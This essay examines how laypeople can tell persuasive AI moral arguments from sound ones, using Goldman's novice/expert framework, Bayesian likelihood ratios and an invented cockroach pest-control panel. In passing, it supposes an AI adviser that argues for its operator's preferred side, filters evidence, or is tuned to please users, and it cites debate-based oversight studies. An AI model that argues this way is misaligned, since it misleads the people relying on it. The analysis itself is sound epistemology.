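# Persuasiveness and soundness when laypeople judge moral arguments made by AI

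## What a layperson judges when an argument seems good

People without training in a field often have to rely on others who claim to have it. Philosophers study how such people can tell which supposed expert to believe, and call this the novice/expert problem. It is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The problem now arises with artificial intelligence too. As Löschke noted in *Credible LLMs* (2025), people increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as experts and advisers in medicine, finance and elsewhere. These models will also argue a moral question on request, and a listener with no background in ethics may have little to go on except how good the argument seems.

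In an invented case, a city must choose between two contracts to control cockroaches in its public housing. One company would spray a cheap poison that kills over several days. The other would charge more to seal walls, clear food waste and trap the remaining cockroaches. The city convenes a panel of residents, none of whom has studied ethics or entomology, and gives them an AI adviser. The adviser argues that if there is a real chance that a creature can suffer, its suffering deserves some weight. It adds that there is a real chance that cockroaches can suffer, and that the poison would make a great many of them die slowly. It concludes that the city should give their suffering some weight when it picks a contract.

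One panel member objects that insects are little machines. The adviser replies courteously and at length, citing findings about insect nervous systems that nobody in the room has heard of. By the end of the evening, several people who had laughed at the idea are drawn to it, but they cannot tell whether that is because the argument is good.

### Soundness and persuasiveness

A "good" argument can mean a sound one or a persuasive one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if no argument of its form could have true premises and a false conclusion. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Many everyday arguments are not meant as deductive proofs, and for those "sound" can mean that the premises are true and strongly support the conclusion. An argument is persuasive to the extent that it moves its audience's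 beliefs, whether or not it is sound. The same argument can therefore persuade one panel and not another, but its soundness does not depend on who hears it.

An argument can persuade without being sound. The logic course notes *Philosophy 112* give this example: some ducks are birds; no birds are mammals; so no ducks are mammals. Every line is true, and a quick reader accepts the argument. But the first premise covers only some ducks, and the argument doesn't rule out that the rest are mammals. The flaw is easier to miss, and matters more, when an argument of the same form has a disputed conclusion: some insects react only by reflex; nothing that reacts only by reflex can suffer; so no insects can suffer. A panel member who already thinks of cockroaches as machines could feel that this settles the matter, although the premises leave open whether insects that do more than react by reflex can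 suffer.

Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, attributes the appeal of fallacies to heuristics, the fast shortcuts people use to solve problems. These shortcuts are reasonable to use, but they sometimes lead people to jump to conclusions the argument doesn't support. On this account, a listener can fall for a bad argument without being foolish, because the shortcuts that mislead them usually work.

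Sound arguments can also fail to persuade. Suppose that birthdays fall evenly and independently over 365 days. The chance that 23 people all have different birthdays is then 365/365 × 364/365 × … × 343/365, or about 49 percent, so it is slightly more likely than not that at least two of them share one. Although the argument is valid, many people refuse to believe this conclusion when they first see it.

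Panel members can tell whether the adviser's argument persuaded them by comparing what they thought before the adviser spoke with what they think now. To establish whether the argument is sound, they would need to know whether there is a real chance that cockroaches suffer and whether a mere chance of suffering is enough to give a creature a claim on the city's budget, which are the questions they wanted advice on.

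### Goldman's layperson and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, framed the problem in the way philosophers still discuss it. A layperson, whom he calls a novice, listens to two putative experts who contradict each other. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them in settling the dispute, and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to decide. Goldman was answering John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman agreed that the layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion, but thought the layperson might have other reasons for believing that this expert has good reasons, or better ones than her opponent. If someone in the street announces a mathematical proposition that you understand but have never considered, you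 have more reason to believe it from a mathematics professor you know than from a nine-year-old child, and you can tell this without doing any mathematics.

An expert's case contains two kinds of statements. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the layperson cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the layperson may be able to check them, immediately or later. In a footnote, Goldman divides esoteric statements into those that are beyond the layperson because of their technical vocabulary and those the layperson understands but still cannot assess. The second group matters a great deal in ethics. Everybody on the panel knows what "a creature's suffering deserves some weight" means. They could check that the poison takes several days to kill by watching a treated kitchen, but they cannot check the moral premise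 by observation. Because it is worded plainly, they may not notice how little they are able to test it.

Goldman then distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in accepting its conclusion. In direct justification, the listener is justified in believing both that the premises are true and that they strongly support the conclusion, and accepts the conclusion on that basis. In indirect justification, the listener infers from how the expert argues that the expert has superior knowledge, and accepts the conclusion for that reason. A panel member with direct justification could defend the conclusion without referring to the adviser, while one with only indirect justification would have to cite how well the adviser argued. Panel members may not know which kind they have, because being impressed by how someone argues can feel much like seeing that a conclusion follows.

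The experts' arguments are the first of five sources of evidence that Goldman thinks a layperson might draw on in choosing between rivals:

- The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's.
- Agreement from other experts. Numbers add weight only where the others are at least partly independent: a guru's thousand followers, who would believe whatever the guru believed, add nothing to the guru's own word.
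- Appraisals by people in a position to judge expertise, which include degrees, professional accreditation and other credentials.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who found in 1999 that 38 percent of the studies of new cancer drugs with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors.
- Track record. Almost nobody in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will be able to look up and see. A person whose esoteric predictions keep coming true in this way must know something that others do not.

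Goldman suspects that track record may be the best of the five sources. But in ethics, no observable event, such as a predicted eclipse, can settle a dispute, and the specialists disagree among themselves. The last four sources are therefore much less useful, and laypeople have to rely more on the first, the arguments themselves.

### Dialectical superiority

Arguments will seldom give the layperson direct justification for believing a conclusion, because too many of the premises are ones only experts can assess, and the opposing expert disputes how well they support the conclusion. Goldman proposes that arguments can still give indirect justification when one speaker shows what he calls dialectical superiority over the other. In his example, the first of two experts answers all of the second's evidence with an "ostensible rebuttal or defeater" (a defeater is a consideration that cancels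 the support the evidence seemed to give), while the second never manages to rebut the first's evidence. The layperson cannot tell whether the first expert's rebuttals are true, or how strongly her unrebutted evidence supports her conclusion. Still, the first expert seems to be doing better in the dispute, and Goldman thinks the layperson may reasonably take this as a sign that she has more information about the subject, a better method for handling it, or both.

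A layperson can see that an argument has been challenged and whether an ostensible answer followed. Judging whether that answer actually defeats the challenge takes specialist knowledge that the layperson lacks.

Getting from this pattern to a belief about cockroaches takes two inferences. The first is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what one has observed. One speaker had an answer to everything and the other did not, and the supposed best explanation is that the first speaker knows more. The second inference is that this greater expertise makes the speaker's conclusion more likely to be true. Either inference can fail without the other. The first fails if something besides knowledge explains the performance, such as practice, a good briefing or a weak opponent. The second can fail even when the winner knows a great deal,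 because Goldman defines "expert" in both a strong and a weak sense. An expert in the strong sense has a large stock of true beliefs about the main questions of a field and the skill to answer new ones. An expert in the weak sense knows the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly but may be largely wrong about the main questions.

Expertise in the weak sense is enough to win a debate. Someone who has read every paper on insect pain, and every reply, will rarely lack a rebuttal, whichever side they take. A language model trained on a great deal of human argument is well placed to have this kind of expertise. But it could know the literature well and still be wrong about whether the city should care about cockroaches.

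The definition also requires a rival. In the pest control case, only the panel members argue against the adviser, so answering their objections shows only that it argues better than a dozen amateurs. If the poison company sent an entomologist and the adviser argued better, the panel would have the sign that Goldman describes. Without such an opponent, the panel has something weaker, the impression of a strong case that no competent person has tried to refute.

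### Polish, and the market for it

Goldman calls dialectical superiority a non-conclusive indicator, and by it he means more than greater debating skill. He also considers the speed and smoothness of a speaker's replies. A quick answer might show that the speaker already knew the opponent's points and had thought them through. But he rates such signs as far more tenuous, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are, and he concludes that the proper use of indirect justification is "a very delicate matter". A quick reply from an AI adviser is almost no evidence that it has thought the matter through, because a chatbot can answer in seconds whether its answer is right or wrong.

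The legal scholar Scott Brewer had considered the same difficulty in a 1998 article on scientific testimony in American courts, where he asked whether judges and jurors could use an expert's demeanour to assess expertise. As Goldman reports, he warned that demeanour is an especially untrustworthy guide where there is a lucrative market for it. If people can pay to acquire an expert's manner, those with the most to gain from looking like experts will do so, and the manner will no longer distinguish those who know from those who do not. Brewer's examples were the age of the sophists and modern adversarial legal systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes the sophists' movement as based on the idea that the art of argument can be taught for use in public debate. Brewer was more pessimistic than Goldman. He thought that a non-expert choosing between sincere experts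 with roughly equal credentials will, on average, do no better than chance.

Psychiatric News described an experiment in which mock jurors watched one of several video versions of an expert witness and rated the witness's credibility on a 20-item scale. They found witnesses who showed little confidence significantly less credible than those who showed a medium or high amount, and rated medium confidence the most credible. Psychiatric News also mentioned a study which found that lawyers and judges prefer experts who display high confidence. Lawyers hire the witnesses, and the experts they choose may not be the ones jurors find most credible or the ones who know the most. Companies that build AI advisers are in a similar position, because they can adjust a model's tone to suit its users, and the model can sound just as patient and assured when it is wrong.

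Grundmann's *Experts*, a later chapter that shares its short title with Goldman's article, argues that it does not help a layperson to ignore manner and attend only to who answered whom. If the layperson simply counts objections raised and questions answered, a quack may score as well as a competent expert, or better. Counting only good objections and correct answers would be reliable, but it is doubtful that anyone who is not already an expert can do it. Grundmann therefore doubts that dialectical performance has any substantial weight. The panel has the same problem, because it can count the adviser's replies about insect nervous systems but cannot judge whether they are correct.

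Grundmann's dilemma is strong, but it does not quite refute Goldman's proposal. Goldman needs only that real experts come out ahead more often than impostors do, and against a lazy or ignorant impostor they presumably would. But those are not the impostors a layperson needs help with. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, grants that dialectical superiority can be used to identify people who barely know an issue or argue badly. In disputes such as the one over climate change, however, he expects both sides to field polished speakers, some of them industry shills. He says well-prepared debaters in such disputes should outshine genuine experts "every single time" unless the experts are skilled debaters too. This is an expectation rather than a finding, and surely too strong as a universal claim. But Levy identifies the right difficulty, because how much a layperson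 can learn from who won an argument depends on how well someone who was wrong could have argued, and a capable AI system can argue well for almost anything.

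## Working out how much a won argument should count

To judge how strongly a won argument supports a claim, a listener has to compare the chance that this speaker would have won if the claim were true with the chance that the speaker would have won if it were false. The first chance divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. In 2001, Goldman used such a ratio to work out how much a second expert's agreement adds to the first expert's word. He did not apply it to dialectical superiority, but it works there too, and it shows why a win by a capable AI may be much weaker evidence than a win by a person.

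### From a win to a degree of belief

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, explains the method with a medical test. One patient in five is sick. The test comes back positive for 90 percent of sick patients and 30 percent of healthy ones. Out of 100 patients, 20 are sick, and 18 of them test positive. The other 80 are healthy, and 24 of them test positive. So 18 of the 42 patients who test positive are sick, which means a patient with a positive result has about a 43 percent chance of being sick.

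The sum is shorter in odds. Before the test, the odds that a patient is sick are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives 3 to 4, which means three chances in seven, again 43 percent. For any claim C and any win W:

odds of C after seeing W = odds of C before × (chance of W if C is true ÷ chance of W if C is false)

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. It holds because the speaker can win with either a true claim or a false one. The probability of each kind of win is the starting probability that the claim is true (or false) times the chance of winning in that case. Once the listener has seen the win, only these two possibilities remain, so the new odds that the claim is true are the first probability divided by the second.

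The figures for the pest control case from here on are invented. Suppose a panel member initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the city should give cockroaches' suffering some weight. A human expert argues that it should, against the poison company's entomologist, and nobody rebuts her by the end of the evening. If she manages this 60 percent of the time when she is right and 20 percent of the time when she is wrong, the ratio is 3, and the panel member should move from 20 percent to 43 percent. This is the same shift as in the medical case, even though the expert wins less often than the test comes back positive, because only the ratio matters. The panel member doesn't need a separate estimate of how much the expert knows, because the 60 and 20 percent figures already account for both of Goldman's inferences, from performance to expertise and from expertise to truth.

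### Why a better arguer can be a poorer guide

An AI adviser in the expert's place might go unrebutted 95 percent of the time when it is right and 90 percent when it is wrong. The ratio would then be 95/90, or about 1.06, and the panel member should move from 20 percent to 21 percent. In 100 such disputes, the adviser would argue for a true claim in 20 and win 19 of them, and it would argue for a false claim in the other 80 and win 72. Of its 91 wins, 19, or about 21 percent, would be for true claims.

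The AI argues better than the expert whether it is right or wrong, but its advantage is largest when the arguer is wrong. In those cases the AI wins 90 percent of the time and the expert wins 20 percent. A win by an arguer who nearly always wins is poor evidence that the arguer is right, just as passing an exam that nearly everybody passes is poor evidence of having studied. The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio of the arguer's win rate when right to its win rate when wrong. Since no one can win more than 100 percent of the time, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the win rate when wrong, which is 1.11 for the AI. Even if the AI never lost when it was right, a win would raise the panel member's confidence in its conclusion only to 22 percent.

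Greater skill would instead raise the ratio if a model improved mainly at the kind of arguing that requires having the facts on one's side. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) points out that making a convincing case is hard, and that an arguer with ordinary resources can't do it for many false claims, so a convincing case is usually at least weak evidence. Early chatbots were ordinary arguers in this sense. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an experiment in which judges sided with a lone AI 74 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 13 percent when it argued for the wrong one, a ratio of nearly 6. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a later experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger lone arguers and became less accurate as a result.

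The limiting case is a ratio of 1, where a false argument is as convincing as a true one. In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls finding Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He broke this cycle by reading other cranks. Several were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, and their theories could not all be true. He concluded that he can't tell true arguments about ancient history from false ones by how they sound, so he should ignore how they sound and keep the belief he started with. He applies this policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

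Alexander's experience also suggests how laypeople might, without learning the subject, estimate the figure they most need, which is the chance that a speaker wins when wrong. They can listen to arguments for incompatible conclusions. For example, the panel could ask its adviser to argue the next evening that cockroaches deserve no weight at all. If the adviser is just as convincing then, the panel knows that this adviser can win when it is wrong.

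A defeat would be stronger evidence than a win. With the figures above, the adviser fails to rebut an objection 5 percent of the time when the adviser is right and 10 percent of the time when the adviser is wrong. A defeat is therefore half as likely if the adviser is right, and it would lower the panel member's confidence in the adviser's conclusion from 20 percent to 11, whereas a win would raise it by one point.

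### What the choice of side adds

The adviser's choice of which conclusion to argue for can also be evidence. Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* illustrates this with two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer works for whichever owner bids more. The owner of box B wins, so the arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills in the reasons above it. However good those reasons are, the conclusion is evidence only of who bid more. A curious person first lists the signs on both boxes, then works out a probability. If the signs had been different, this person's conclusion would have been different too, so it is evidence about the diamond.

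Suppose the AI adviser argues only for what it believes, and its beliefs on questions like this are right 80 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. It will then argue for the claim 80 percent of the time if the claim is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. That gives its choice of side a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the panel member's probability for the claim from 20 percent to 50 percent before the adviser has given any reasons. If the adviser instead picks whatever side its audience or operator wants, and what they want is unrelated to the truth, the ratio is 1.

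The two ratios multiply. An honest adviser that picks its side and then wins has a combined ratio of 4 × 1.06, or about 4.2, which leaves the panel member at 51 percent. Nearly all of that effect comes from the adviser announcing its view, and the long, courteous argument that impressed the room added one percentage point.

Doubt about the adviser's honesty can greatly reduce how much its argument should count. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to follow its own belief or its operator, who wants the panel to care about cockroaches. It will then argue for the claim 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 60 percent of the time if it is false. The ratio of these two chances is 1.5 instead of 4, so the panel member ends up 27 percent confident in the claim instead of 50. If the operator is the poison company and the adviser still argues for the cockroaches, the ratio remains 4, because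 the adviser would only do so when following its own belief.

A sincere argument can still be wrong, and its sincerity may make the error harder to catch. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that AI systems argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared lone AI arguers that chose their side with ones that were assigned a side. When the arguer was on the wrong side, judges did worse if it had chosen that side itself. This may be because an AI that chooses for itself picks the wrong answer mostly on questions where that answer looks good.

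An arguer also selects which facts to mention, and this can mislead even when every statement is true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, which brings the chance to about 89 percent. If the speaker reports every head and omits the tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is about 6 percent. The panel faces a similar problem with the findings on insect nervous systems. Each finding may be real, but what they show together depends on whether the adviser would have mentioned findings on the other side.

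### One arguer, two unequal arguers and two equal ones

How much a win should count also depends on who, if anyone, was arguing back. The table gives invented figures for a panel member who starts at 20 percent and learns nothing from the choice of side.

| Situation | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Ratio | Belief after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, no competent opponent | 99% | 98% | 1.01 | 20% |
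| AI against a weaker human | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Two equal AIs, truth is no help | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Two equal AIs, truth helps a little | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Two equal AIs, truth helps a lot | 75% | 25% | 3 | 43% |

When nobody competent argues back, the AI's argument will go unrebutted almost regardless of the facts. A contest between unequal sides is only slightly more informative, because the stronger side was expected to win anyway and the panel learns much only if it loses.

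When two copies of the same model argue opposite answers, neither has an advantage in skill. If one of them must win and the side with the truth has a 60 percent chance, the other has a 40 percent chance. This ratio depends on how much it helps to be right, and making both models more skilful by the same amount need not lower it. But if the organisers assign the sides, the panel loses whatever it could have learned from a model's own choice of side. Two very able debaters may also answer every objection, in which case neither shows dialectical superiority and the panel has no more reason than before to favour either answer.

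Yudkowsky thinks hearing two opposed arguers is almost as good as hearing one honest inquirer, because together they have a motive to present all the evidence. He limits this claim to questions with two possible answers. The panel's question may have more than two, since the best policy might be a third contract that neither side has any reason to mention.

Being right may also be a handicap. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, imagines a scientist debating someone who believes that the Earth is flat. The flat-Earther has only a limited number of well-known arguments to prepare for, and the replies only have to sound plausible to laypeople. The scientist faces a practically unlimited supply of bad arguments and can't prepare for them all. If the side that was right won only 40 percent of such debates, the ratio would be 0.67, and a win should lower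 a listener's belief in the winner's claim from 20 percent to 14 percent.

Harris concedes that flat-Earthers have favourite arguments, which a scientist can prepare for, but he expects the flat-Earther to respond by improvising another. Harris's case depends a good deal on the scientist being caught off guard. Surprise should matter less between two AI systems that can both recall most of the literature and answer within seconds, although the side that is wrong could still make things up.

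### Whether Goldman had already excluded debating skill

A defender of Goldman could object that these figures measure debating skill, which Goldman distinguished from dialectical superiority. On this view, an AI that wins 90 percent of the time when it is wrong is not an example of what he recommended.

The panel can act only on what it can see. If the definition required real rebuttals and not just ostensible ones, the ratio would be much better, but the panel would face Grundmann's dilemma and could not tell when the condition was met. So the chance of a win when wrong has to include every evening on which the panel would believe it had seen an informed speaker defeat a less informed one, even when it was mistaken. Excluding debating skill from the definition does not remove the evenings on which the panel was mistaken.

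How much a won argument should count depends partly on how well laypeople can tell an informed rebuttal from one that only looks informed. They can do this to some extent. A panel member can notice that a reply addresses a different objection or contradicts something the adviser said an hour earlier. The opponent's reaction also helps. Levy grants in a footnote that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working out an answer from scratch, since the judge can build on whatever the rival experts agree about. If the company's entomologist admits that a finding about insect nervous systems is real, the panel has good reason to accept it, because the entomologist had a strong motive to deny it. But a weak opponent may concede false claims, and the points still in dispute are usually the ones that decide the question.

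The philosopher David Matheson proposed in 2005 that laypeople should also consider how coherently a speaker fits the evidence together. Harris replies that conspiracy theorists are good at this. They take small anomalies, such as the flag that seems to flutter in the photograph from the Moon, and combine them into a story that appears to explain more than the official account. He also notes that a fake expert can use a language model to produce credible-looking arguments. A fluent model can write a coherent story for either side of the cockroach question, so coherence won't help laypeople much in telling the informed rebuttals from the others.

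### Whether novices can use such signs at all

Levy's main objection applies to all five of Goldman's sources of evidence. He accepts that they are appropriate for telling reliable experts from unreliable ones and that people do use them, but he argues that using them well takes expertise that novices lack. To weigh agreement among experts, for instance, a novice would have to tell proper reliance on colleagues from groupthink. That takes knowledge of the field, because scientists have to rely on one another constantly. Track records have a similar problem. If your new brake pads work, you know that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

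Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges a question in somebody else's field. Someone who can reliably assess how viruses evolve will typically not be competent to say whether lockdowns do more good than harm. Novices who choose between experts by judging the dispute themselves are also ruling on a question outside their competence, and with less training. Levy argues that if experts should distrust the verdicts they reach this way, novices should distrust theirs too.

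On his account, people in practice extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities trusts a professor. Climate sceptics who believe the wrong experts are doing the same thing from a different starting point, and telling them to check credentials won't help.

Harris adds that good intellectual practice can look bad from outside. Biologists often seem closed-minded when they refuse to debate creationists, and scientists seem not to think for themselves when they take most of their colleagues' results on trust. Promoters of conspiracy theories, meanwhile, challenge everyone to debates and tell their audiences to do their own research. Harris doubts that experts can fix this by behaving more like their rivals. A scientist who insisted on checking everything personally would get very little done, and one who gave every fringe theory a full hearing would waste time and might come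 to believe some of them.

Refusing to engage may also have a drawback. Hrishikesh Joshi argues that laypeople lose their grounds for trusting experts unless they see the experts address even poor objections. Levy sets out to answer him in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*. An AI adviser avoids this problem because it can patiently answer every objection from every resident at almost no cost. But it can do so whether it is right or wrong, so its apparent open-mindedness is weak evidence that it is right.

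Harris is not entirely pessimistic. He thinks people could learn that showy open-mindedness is no guide to a speaker's character, as most have learned about a used car salesman's friendliness. That would mean raising their estimate of how often a speaker who is wrong makes a good impression. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that outsiders with relevant skills and evidence can defend their trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they have a well-tuned sense of how and to whom they should defer. This defence is more useful to an economist with views on epidemics than to a panel of residents who have studied neither ethics nor entomology.

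A better reply to Levy is that a novice doesn't have to judge the dispute to use its outcome. Patients can learn something from a positive test without knowing any chemistry, as long as somebody has measured how often the test is positive in the sick and in the healthy. In the same way, a panel could use the result of a debate if somebody had measured how often this kind of arguer wins when it is right and when it is wrong. Levy could correctly answer that the panel would then be trusting whoever did the measuring, but trusting a published error rate is much easier than deciding who is right about insect pain. The more serious difficulty is that measuring the rate requires questions with known answers. Researchers can find those in medicine or reading comprehension, but disputed moral questions have no agreed answers, so the panel would have to borrow a rate from another subject and hope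 that it applies.

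## Looking for other evidence about a moral adviser

People choosing a surgeon ask how earlier patients fared, what other doctors think, where the surgeon trained and who profits from the operation, but they seldom judge the surgeon's arguments. Those four questions correspond to the other four sources on Goldman's list, and the panel could ask them about its AI adviser. It would learn something about how well the adviser knows insects and pest control, but much less about whether the adviser is right that cockroaches' suffering deserves weight.

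### Why moral claims rarely become checkable

Anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check Goldman's eclipse forecast on the day, and laypeople can check many repairs in the same way. A driver can't tell beforehand which repair will fix a broken car, but can tell afterwards that the car runs. Because a mechanic has many possible repairs to choose from, a long run of successes is unlikely to be luck.

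People could also check some of the adviser's claims later. If it predicts that sealing the walls will halve the number of cockroaches in the traps by spring, anyone can count them then. But the claim that "a creature's suffering deserves some weight" can't be checked this way, because residents who disagree about it can still expect the same things to happen in the kitchens.

Moral theories have something like predictions. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) explains that utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should do whatever best promotes welfare) implies that doctors may sometimes hasten a dying patient's death at the patient's request. People who find that verdict plausible may count it in the theory's favour. However, the verdict is a disputed moral claim. An astronomer's critics can at least agree on whether a predicted eclipse happened, whereas people consult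 a moral expert partly to find out which verdicts they should accept.

Later moral opinion is weaker evidence about a moral adviser than an eclipse is about an astronomer who predicted it. Early opponents of slavery were often in a minority, and almost everyone now agrees with them. But counting this as a correct forecast, rather than just a successful campaign, requires judging that slavery is wrong. That judgment is easy, but it is a moral judgment and not an observation, and people may never reach comparable agreement about insects. An AI that talks to millions of people could also help create the opinion that later seems to prove it right.

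The panel member's own later judgment is a better candidate. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, points out that people facing a serious moral decision gather facts, compare similar cases, look for their own biases and talk to people they respect. They do this because they expect to judge better afterwards. An adviser who kept telling you in minutes what you came to believe after months of such work would have a kind of track record. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, imagines a friend, Samantha, who reaches in moments the moral conclusions that take the narrator a month. When a plagiarism case needs an answer at once, the narrator sensibly defers to her. But to test an AI this way, you would have to do your months of thinking without it, because otherwise your eventual agreement might only show that it had been persuading you.

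### What soundness means if there are no moral facts

Some people will say that no observation settles the cockroach question because there is no fact to find. This matters for the meaning of "sound", since a sound argument needs true premises. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that ordinary moral claims are false because they presuppose objective values that don't exist. If he is right, the adviser's argument is unsound, and so is any argument for the cheap poison that relies on a moral premise.

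Less drastic views let moral claims be true or correct by some human standard, such as what people would accept if they knew the facts and held consistent views. An argument is then sound if its moral premises meet that standard, its other premises are true, and together they support its conclusion. A persuasive argument can still be unsound, because what persuades a tired resident may not be what the same resident would accept after reflection. In *Artificial moral experts*, Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) argue that even subjective judgments can be better or worse by some standard, as in film criticism. In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce take no position on whether mind-independent moral facts exist and ask whether people can at least agree on criteria for whom to trust.

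On these views, the panel therefore still has the same problem, but it is milder. If the right answer depends on what the residents would accept on reflection, they have some access to it that they would lack if it were independent of them.

### The credentials problem

Cholbi argued in 2007 that people who need a moral expert can't identify one. He called this the credentials problem. As Nguyen reconstructs it, the argument goes like this:

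1. A moral expert is someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice.
2. To recognise such a person, you have to recognise that the advice is correct, or at least that the reasons for it are good.
3. Recognising either of these takes moral expertise.
4. Non-experts lack that expertise, so they can't recognise an expert.
5. Experts can recognise one another, but they don't need the advice.

Nguyen notices that the argument overlooks a way for laypeople to check experts indirectly. A layperson can't judge particle physics, but can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physicists. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration. It only works when a field that laypeople can check depends on the one they can't. An engineer's mistaken moral view about insects, for example, would not make a reactor fail. If laypeople can't test a field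 directly or indirectly, Nguyen calls it a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise experts. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples.

He then rejects the last step of the credentials argument because it divides people into complete novices and experts who need no help. Hardly anyone is a complete novice in morality. Cholbi himself says in his later chapter that nearly everybody knows there is a presumption against deceiving or hurting people. He still holds that experts don't need to trust each other, and treats a lawyer who hires another lawyer for her own case as a non-expert for that purpose. But this seems to concede the premise Nguyen needs, that somebody can be competent enough to choose an adviser and still have a use for the advice.

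In one of Nguyen's examples, a man who knows he is poor at noticing racial insensitivity asks his friend Jed about a Halloween costume. He can't judge Jed's answer, but he has found Jed perceptive about other moral matters and infers that Jed is probably perceptive about this one too. The residents might likewise trust the adviser about cockroaches because they have found it sensible about dogs and horses.

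This inference is weaker with an AI than with Jed. People differ a lot in moral perceptiveness, so Jed's good sense on other matters is informative. A chatbot trained on a vast amount of human writing will almost certainly say that it is wrong to torment a dog, whether or not it is right about cockroaches, so the likelihood ratio for that answer is close to 1. The panel would need questions that good and bad advisers answer differently, but the residents tend to trust their own judgment least on those questions.

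People who choose advisers by their own moral judgment also risk what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone with roughly sound judgment will pick advisers who improve it, but a racist will pick a more fanatical racist, whose agreement will then seem to confirm the choice. This can happen without either person being lazy or dishonest. An AI adviser that adapts to its user could speed up the process, since the user would not have to look for someone who agrees.

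Trusting everybody equally does not solve the problem. Nguyen cites computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which agents let all the others influence them. This led them towards the truth only if the more confident agents were also more often correct. Otherwise, it spread whatever beliefs were most entrenched. A chatbot's confident tone is no reason to assume that it is more often correct.

### The missing independent check

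Sarah McGrath's argument is more about disagreement than ignorance. Lackey reports in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that McGrath thinks experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check, a way to see who is getting things right that is not itself seriously controversial. An eye exam provides such a check for eyesight, but McGrath thinks morality has no equivalent.

Nguyen finds this argument much stronger than the credentials problem. A single resident with decent judgment may find a good adviser, but a panel whose members disagree needs one that all of them have reason to trust, and people with different moral outlooks will rate advisers differently. If the residents who already pity insects find the adviser wise and the others find it soft-headed, the panel can't settle the contract by appealing to the adviser's expertise.

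Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that the demand for an independent check is too strong. None of us has such a check on our own moral judgment, so if we couldn't trust an adviser without one, we couldn't trust ourselves either. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that moral knowledge is impossible, since people know without an independent check that torturing someone for fun is wrong. But it doesn't establish how far a resident should move from their own opinion towards the adviser's. The adviser's judgment also differs somewhat from the resident's, because a company may have adjusted it to appeal to customers.

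#### Feedback from people who took the advice

The philosopher Amber Riaz proposed in 2021 that moral advisers can be checked independently by what happens to people who take their advice. Riaz uses "feedback" to mean certain good or bad changes in advisees' lives after they start acting on the advice, while nothing else significant changes for them. Observers use this feedback, ordinary beliefs about how lives go, and what they know of the advisee's situation to infer that the advice was correct. If an adviser turns out to be correct in a high proportion of cases, the best explanation is that the adviser has moral knowledge.

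Suppose a man asks his aunt whether he should keep lying to protect a brother who drinks. She tells him to stop, and a year later the brothers get along better than they have in a decade. If things go this well for most people who consult her, the neighbours have some reason to think she understands such matters. They need a little moral judgment of their own to see that the change is for the better. Riaz accepts this but replies that judgment this elementary does not make the adviser unnecessary.

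This is a reasonable account of how people come to trust a wise relative, and it counters the claim that a layperson can never check any moral advice. It best fits a close-knit community where people know each other's business, but chatbot users are mostly strangers to one another. A developer could make up for that by following thousands of users and comparing them with similar people who received different advice, which a small community could not do.

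These changes may not show whether the advice was morally good, because doing the right thing can make a person's life worse. Riaz grants that what is morally good often differs from what is good for the person. People might give an adviser excellent reviews for bad moral advice, such as telling them to keep the wallets they found.

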